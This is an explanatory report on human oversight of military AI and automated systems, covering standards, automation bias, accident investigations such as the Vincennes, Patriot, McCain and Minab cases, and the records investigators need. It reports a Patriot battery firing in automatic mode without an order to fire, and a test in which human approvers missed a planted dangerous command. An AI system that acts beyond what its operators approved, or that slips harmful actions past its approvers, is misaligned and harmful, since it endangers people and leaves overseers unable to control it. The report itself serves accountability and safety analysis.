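| Document | Version | What it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-1472 | Revision H, 2020 | US military equipment, where a contract cites it | Detailed design criteria for displays, controls and alarms |
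| DoD Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | US autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems | An interface that trained operators understand, and realistic testing |
| UK JSP 936 | Part 1, November 2024 | AI across UK defence | Accountable people who understand the AI as far as their role requires |
| ISO 9241-210 | 2019 | Interactive systems of any kind | A design process that involves users and tests designs with them |
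| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2024, with dates amended in 2026 | High-risk AI outside military use | A design that lets people oversee, override and stop the system |

MIL-STD-1472 and ISO 9241-210 complement each other. The military standard helps an inspector decide whether text is legible or an alarm is audible, but a screen can meet such criteria and still lead operators to accept wrong labels. The ISO standard describes how to run the project, so a team can follow it and still produce a poor interface.

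The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires an interface to make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing must be realistic and allow for opponents who adapt. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. At the second review, they verify that the interface, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. Once a weapon is in service, the military must monitor whether changes in its design or surroundings require more tests.

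The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapon systems, which may exclude much of the software in a command post. It may also change soon. In a memorandum, the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days, and the update was still pending in July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A team should check for a new version before relying on the 2023 text.

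Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Providers of high-risk systems must enable human overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of this tendency, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

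These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 can therefore apply to a defence company's recruitment software but not to its targeting software.

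### A person present and a person who catches errors

These rules do not require a human to approve every use of force, although people often assume they do. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, corrects a US Army colonel who said in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human within the decision cycle. The 2012 directive then in force contained no such requirement. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Just Security notes, that phrase has no formal or agreed definition, and the United States said in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances.

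Even a rule that a person must approve every action would not show that the person catches errors. Anthropic's testers had to approve each command, and most of them still let the planted dangerous one through. None of the five documents specifies what share of the system's errors operators must catch. An interface could report its status clearly, have a working stop button and carry a warning about automation bias while its operators accept nearly every wrong label.

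An organisation can fill this gap in its own contracts by specifying a result as well as a feature. For the aircraft classifier, the requirement might read:

> Forty serving analysts each work a simulated shift of 200 tracks at normal workload. Each shift includes one military aircraft that the software has labelled "civil airliner". At least 34 of the 40 analysts must reject that label, and the group must reject no more than 3 per cent of correct labels. The supplier repeats the test after any major change to the model or the display.

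Thirty-four catches out of 40 (85 per cent) is the lowest score that puts the whole 95 per cent interval above 70 per cent. Without the limit on rejecting correct labels, analysts could pass by rejecting everything.

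## Investigating the interface's part in an accident

Suppose an interface passes such a test, and a year later an analyst accepts the label "civil airliner" for a military aircraft that then bombs a base. People will probably blame the analyst or the software, but a design team cannot learn what to change from either verdict. The flight plan behind the label may have been three days old, the analyst may have had twenty seconds to decide, and a commander may have told the crew to stop querying labels. If removing any one of these factors would have prevented the accident, all three are causes, and dividing the blame into percentages makes no sense.

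### Separating the causes

For each of seven possible causes, an investigator can find the record that would show it and ask whether a different screen would have changed the outcome.

| Possible cause | Record that would show it | Could a different screen have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Each reading, with its source and age | Yes, if the system could tell that the data was old or contradictory |
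| Model or rule | Software version, settings and output, rerun on the same inputs | Only by exposing evidence against the output |
| Display | A replay of what each screen showed | Yes, if the operator had time to act on it |
| Procedure | Orders and checklists in force, voice recordings | Sometimes, by building in a missing step |
| Staffing and time | Rosters, open cases per person, seconds per decision | A little, by making checks quicker |
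| Training | Training records, and how other crews handle the same case | Partly, because a clearer screen needs less training |
| Command pressure | Messages, deadlines, waived checks | Seldom, unless the software can refuse to continue |

The last column is easy to fill in badly, because an investigator who already knows that the aircraft was military will see at once which reading should have been larger. To guard against this, the investigator should describe one specific alternative screen that uses only data the system had at the time, and say when the operator would have seen it and what they could still have done.

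Better still, investigators can replay the case to crews who don't know how it ended, using both the original display and a new one. If 12 of 20 crews repeat the error with the original display and 3 of 20 with the new one, the display mattered a great deal. If 12 of 20 repeat it with each, the cause probably lies elsewhere.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the formal US investigation, compared the crew's beliefs with data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. According to the tapes, it was climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet at about 380 knots and transmitting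 a civilian identification code.

Fogarty's report concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and fixation on the task may have led people to distort the data without realising it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report but asked for better displays. The captain's large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to compare successive figures on a small readout to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

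One operator also reported a military identification code. Fogarty thought the operator had probably picked up a different aircraft's code, having left a range setting on the airport the airliner had departed from, which military aircraft also used. A display that tied each identification reading to the selected track would have prevented that mistake.

Kristen Dotterway's 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School offers another explanation for the false descent. Aegis first gave the airliner one track number, then replaced it with a number from another ship. The old number soon went to a distant US attack aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the airliner by its old number would have read the attack aircraft's data.

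These explanations call for different fixes. If stress distorted what people saw, a larger altitude figure might have helped, though they might have misread that too. If they correctly read the wrong aircraft's data, the software should not have reused the track number so soon. To tell which explanation is right, investigators need a record of which track each person had open at each moment.

An arrow on the large screen showing that the aircraft was climbing would have contradicted the spoken reports and might well have changed the outcome. But the captain had less than four minutes to decide after he first regarded the aircraft as a possible threat. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the aircraft did not answer radio warnings. In the account of Commander David Carlson, whose frigate *Sides* was nearby, command mattered more than the display. He wrote in the naval journal *Proceedings*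 in 1989 that he had judged the aircraft to be no threat, and he blamed the cruiser's aggressive handling.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The classification rule was broad enough to fit an aircraft descending towards the battery. The crew thought they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider air picture, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified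 the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited.

A better display could have done little about the missing evidence, but it could have shown how long the crew could safely wait, or how well the track fitted an aircraft, not only a missile. Even then, the crew's training and rules of engagement would still have favoured firing quickly in self-defence.

The board listed the classification rule, training, procedures and the identification equipment among the contributory factors, but did not list the display separately. A US Defense Science Board task force, which reported in 2005 on Patriot's performance in the whole war, described a largely automatic system whose operators "were trained to trust the system's software". It recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control.

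The task force also pointed to the conditions in which Patriot was used. Its designers had expected heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, its batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, roughly 4,500 for every missile. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to endanger a friendly aircraft eventually.

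The second shootdown may have involved a different display problem. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) recounts that the battery's software mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and that the crew received an order to bring the launchers to "ready". Nobody ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If that account is right, a message beside the control, such as "launchers will fire without further approval", could have prevented the shootdown. The crew would have seen it as they were about to ready the launchers, and could have acted on it without deciding whether the track was a missile.

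### The USS John S. McCain, 2017

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Minutes earlier, the captain had noticed the helmsman struggling to manage both course and speed, and ordered a second sailor at the next station to take over speed. While transferring the controls on touchscreens, the crew unknowingly moved the steering to the second station as well.

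The helmsman reported a loss of steering, although the rudder still worked. The two on-screen throttles were not linked, so the second sailor then slowed only one propeller, which made the ship turn further. The collision happened about five minutes after the captain's order.

In its 2017 report, the US Navy blamed mistakes in operating the steering and propulsion, crew members who did not know the system well enough, and the captain's judgement. Singapore's investigators likewise described a series of missteps during the transfer of controls. The US National Transportation Safety Board went further in 2019, giving the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the touchscreen design had made the crew's errors more likely. The crew were also using a backup mode that let someone at one station take the steering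 without the agreement of the person at the other.

Of the three cases, this one has the best evidence that the interface contributed to the accident. Requiring both stations to confirm a transfer, or displaying a large sign naming the station in control, would have directly addressed the first error, and linking the throttles would have addressed the second. The Navy later decided to return to physical throttles on its destroyers.

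Other crews had sailed with the same screens without colliding, so the design alone was not enough to cause an accident. Some of the sailors on watch had come from a ship with a different steering system, and the bridge team had averaged only about five hours of sleep in the previous day. A clearer screen helps most when sailors are tired or new to the system, which is a reason not to treat training and design as rival explanations.

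### The Maven Smart System's screens and speed

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, helps the US military find and select targets. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes it as a "single visualization tool" that combines feeds from drones, satellites and other sources. AI models, trained on images and drone video, mark objects in those feeds.

Little about Maven's screens is public. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that yellow boxes marked possible targets and blue ones marked friendly forces or no-strike areas. An officer told her he could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven (one every 45 seconds), compared with 30 without it (one every two minutes).

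The best-known claim about staffing comes from Emelia Probasco's 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She reported that about 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This compares exercises with a real war two decades earlier, and much else in targeting had changed. But even if the hundredfold difference is badly exaggerated, the reduction in staff could still be large.

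Neither claim includes how many wrong targets people caught. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. At those rates, an officer who accepted every label would pass 32 wrong ones an hour with Maven (40 per cent of 80) and about five without it (16 per cent of 30). The models have probably improved since, and identifying an object is only one step in approving a target. But the calculation shows why speed figures should be reported with the share of wrong targets that people caught.

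A 2019 raid shows how much the wording on a screen could matter. When US forces attacked the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor told the broadcaster NPR that he and his friends were farm labourers on their way home. Two of the friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

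Maven may have correctly detected a vehicle, but that does not establish whether anyone had good evidence that the people inside were fighters. A box that flags a "vehicle" can easily suggest that they were. Shabibi's account does not describe what the commander saw, so the case cannot show whether the display encouraged that inference.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi looked for Maven's effect in a larger set of strikes, in an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026. Airwars, which records civilian harm, had tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Manson reports that the military introduced Maven there in December 2017, and Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts.

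| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths per 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or about 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the rise in deaths per strike.

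The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. The share went from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31). Because these numbers are small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

Maven's designers wanted to find more targets faster, so strikes should have increased if it worked. But other changes would also have increased the number of strikes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without AI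 in the same months.

The analysis weakens the claim that AI made targeting safer, because the figures show no sign of improvement. It can't establish that Maven caused the deaths, as Shabibi accepts, and it provides no evidence about the interface. Palantir replied to Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Bloomberg's investigation put the number of children killed at at least 123. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died.

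Press reports agree most closely on the role of outdated intelligence. According to Just Security, the preliminary US inquiry found that the error came from old target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the site was military.

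Reports of ignored warnings describe two different failures. In the first, the warning was in the system. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling people to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", according to sources quoted by Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

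In the second, the warning never reached the target list. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, from The Decoder, relays reporting that an analyst noted in 2019 that the site was a school, but recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database. *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes* (2026), from Senator Kaine's office, asks why the school stayed on the list for years after that kind of warning, and what procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns.

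Both accounts can be true, because different people may have seen different screens, but they call for different remedies. Linking the two tools could have shown the note to whoever approved the target. Some targeting experts also want software to cross-check targets against public maps. Neither measure would stop a commander who had already decided to bypass warnings. To prevent that, the software would have to block a target with old data until someone re-verified it or a named officer signed for the exception.

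Such a block takes time to clear. If 300 of 1,000 targets had old data and each took 20 minutes to re-verify, the work would take 100 analyst-hours, or five hours for a team of 20. Five hours matters on the first day of a war, but a commander could have the most doubtful targets checked first or leave them until the next day.

"Over-reliance on AI" could also mean either a choice about how to divide work between people and AI or automation bias in an operator. Erfan writes that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed over-reliance on AI, old imagery and staffing cuts, and that the military had used AI for work that once took analysts hours. This describes a choice about dividing work, but doesn't show automation bias in any particular operator. The headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than the findings it summarises.

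Other officials have played down AI's part. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the strike probably reflected a common human error, and officials told reporters that a fault in an AI-assisted tool was unlikely. Lawfare likewise treats the strike as the kind of mistake that an earlier Pentagon programme, with about 166 staff working to reduce civilian harm, had aimed to prevent. These accounts don't rule out organisational over-reliance, since people decide how much checking to leave to software.

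In September 2026, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported Palantir's reply that there is no evidence its software was at fault, though no public evidence clears the software either.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. An officer from outside US Central Command submitted an initial report in April, but the command kept it. Cohen's sources said the command had also restricted access to interviews with the people involved. The usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike, had not begun by early July. A US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry replaced this stage, and that the failures went back years.

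### How quickly people approve targets

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of Defense News's coverage, says the central concern is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. This is a useful test because a better screen can supply information but not authority, and it saves time only if it makes checking easier.

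The hearing appears to be the one the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission lists as *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Its witnesses came from human rights groups and research institutes. Their warning is consistent with the experiments on approval prompts, but the coverage doesn't include measured approval times.

Investigators can't work out those times from the number of strikes. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. One person approving 1,000 targets in that time would have 86 seconds for each. Ten people working 12 hours each would have 7.2 minutes per target. Semafor also describes human reviewers checking targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, so they could have done much of the work earlier. Without a log, nobody can tell whether the person who approved the school as a target spent ten seconds or ten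 minutes on it.

### Which claims the public record supports

| Claim about Minab | What the public record offers | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The target data was years old | Consistent reports from several outlets, citing officials | The target's file and its history |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Anonymous sources who spoke to CNN | A log of each warning and who dismissed it |
| The analyst's note was invisible to those approving the strike | Reports that the tools had no link | A replay of their screens |
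| Operators trusted a wrong AI recommendation | Nothing public that shows one | The software's output and their responses to it |
| Approval was too quick for a proper check | General testimony and strike totals | The time each reviewer had the target open |

The first claim is well supported and the second is credible. Together they justify fixing the way old data enters the target list and making warnings harder to bypass. The other three claims, about what operators saw and for how long, remain open.

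Even the second claim leaves out how many targets in Iran carried the same age warning, which a designer needs to know. If nearly all of them did, the warning didn't help commanders find the dangerous ones, and they may have dismissed it as analysts dismiss any alert that is always on. Ignoring it is much harder to excuse if only a few dozen targets carried it.

### Records a system should keep

The cases above suggest what investigators will need:

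| Record | What to keep | Case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Each reading, when someone observed it and when someone last confirmed it | Minab |
| Software | Version, settings, mode, output and confidence | Patriot |
| Screens | What each display showed, and when each panel opened and closed | Vincennes |
| Actions | Every selection, query, approval and override, with any first answer | Vincennes |
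| Warnings | Who dismissed each one, their reason, and how many other cases carried it | Minab |
| Control | Which person or station was in charge, and every transfer | McCain |
| Workload | Open cases, people on shift and hours since they slept | McCain |
| Orders | Deadlines, quotas, waived checks and voice traffic | Vincennes, Minab |

All of these records need timestamps from the same clock. If the voice recording runs 20 seconds behind the screen log, an investigator may match a spoken report to the wrong reading. Each aircraft or target also needs an identifier that stays the same even if its track number or database changes.

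Recording the screens is practical. Video from 40 screens at 2 megabits per second takes up about 860 gigabytes a day. Storing the data and display settings and redrawing the screens later takes much less space, but the team must then also keep the version of the software that was in use at the time.

A log records how long a panel was open, but not whether the operator read or understood it, so investigators still need interviews, preferably before anyone has seen the replay. Operators will speak more freely if the safety investigation is separate from any disciplinary one.

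The note about the school dated from 2019 and the strike came in 2026, so records of a target's history should be kept for as long as the target stays on the list and for some years afterwards. A body outside the chain of command should hold a second copy that nobody can edit, because the command under investigation may have reasons to withhold its own.

A team can test its logs before an accident happens. After an exercise, it can pick one decision and ask someone who wasn't there to work out from the records alone what the operator saw, for how long, and what else needed the operator's attention. If that person can't do this for a routine track when little else was happening, an investigator probably won't be able to do it after an accident.
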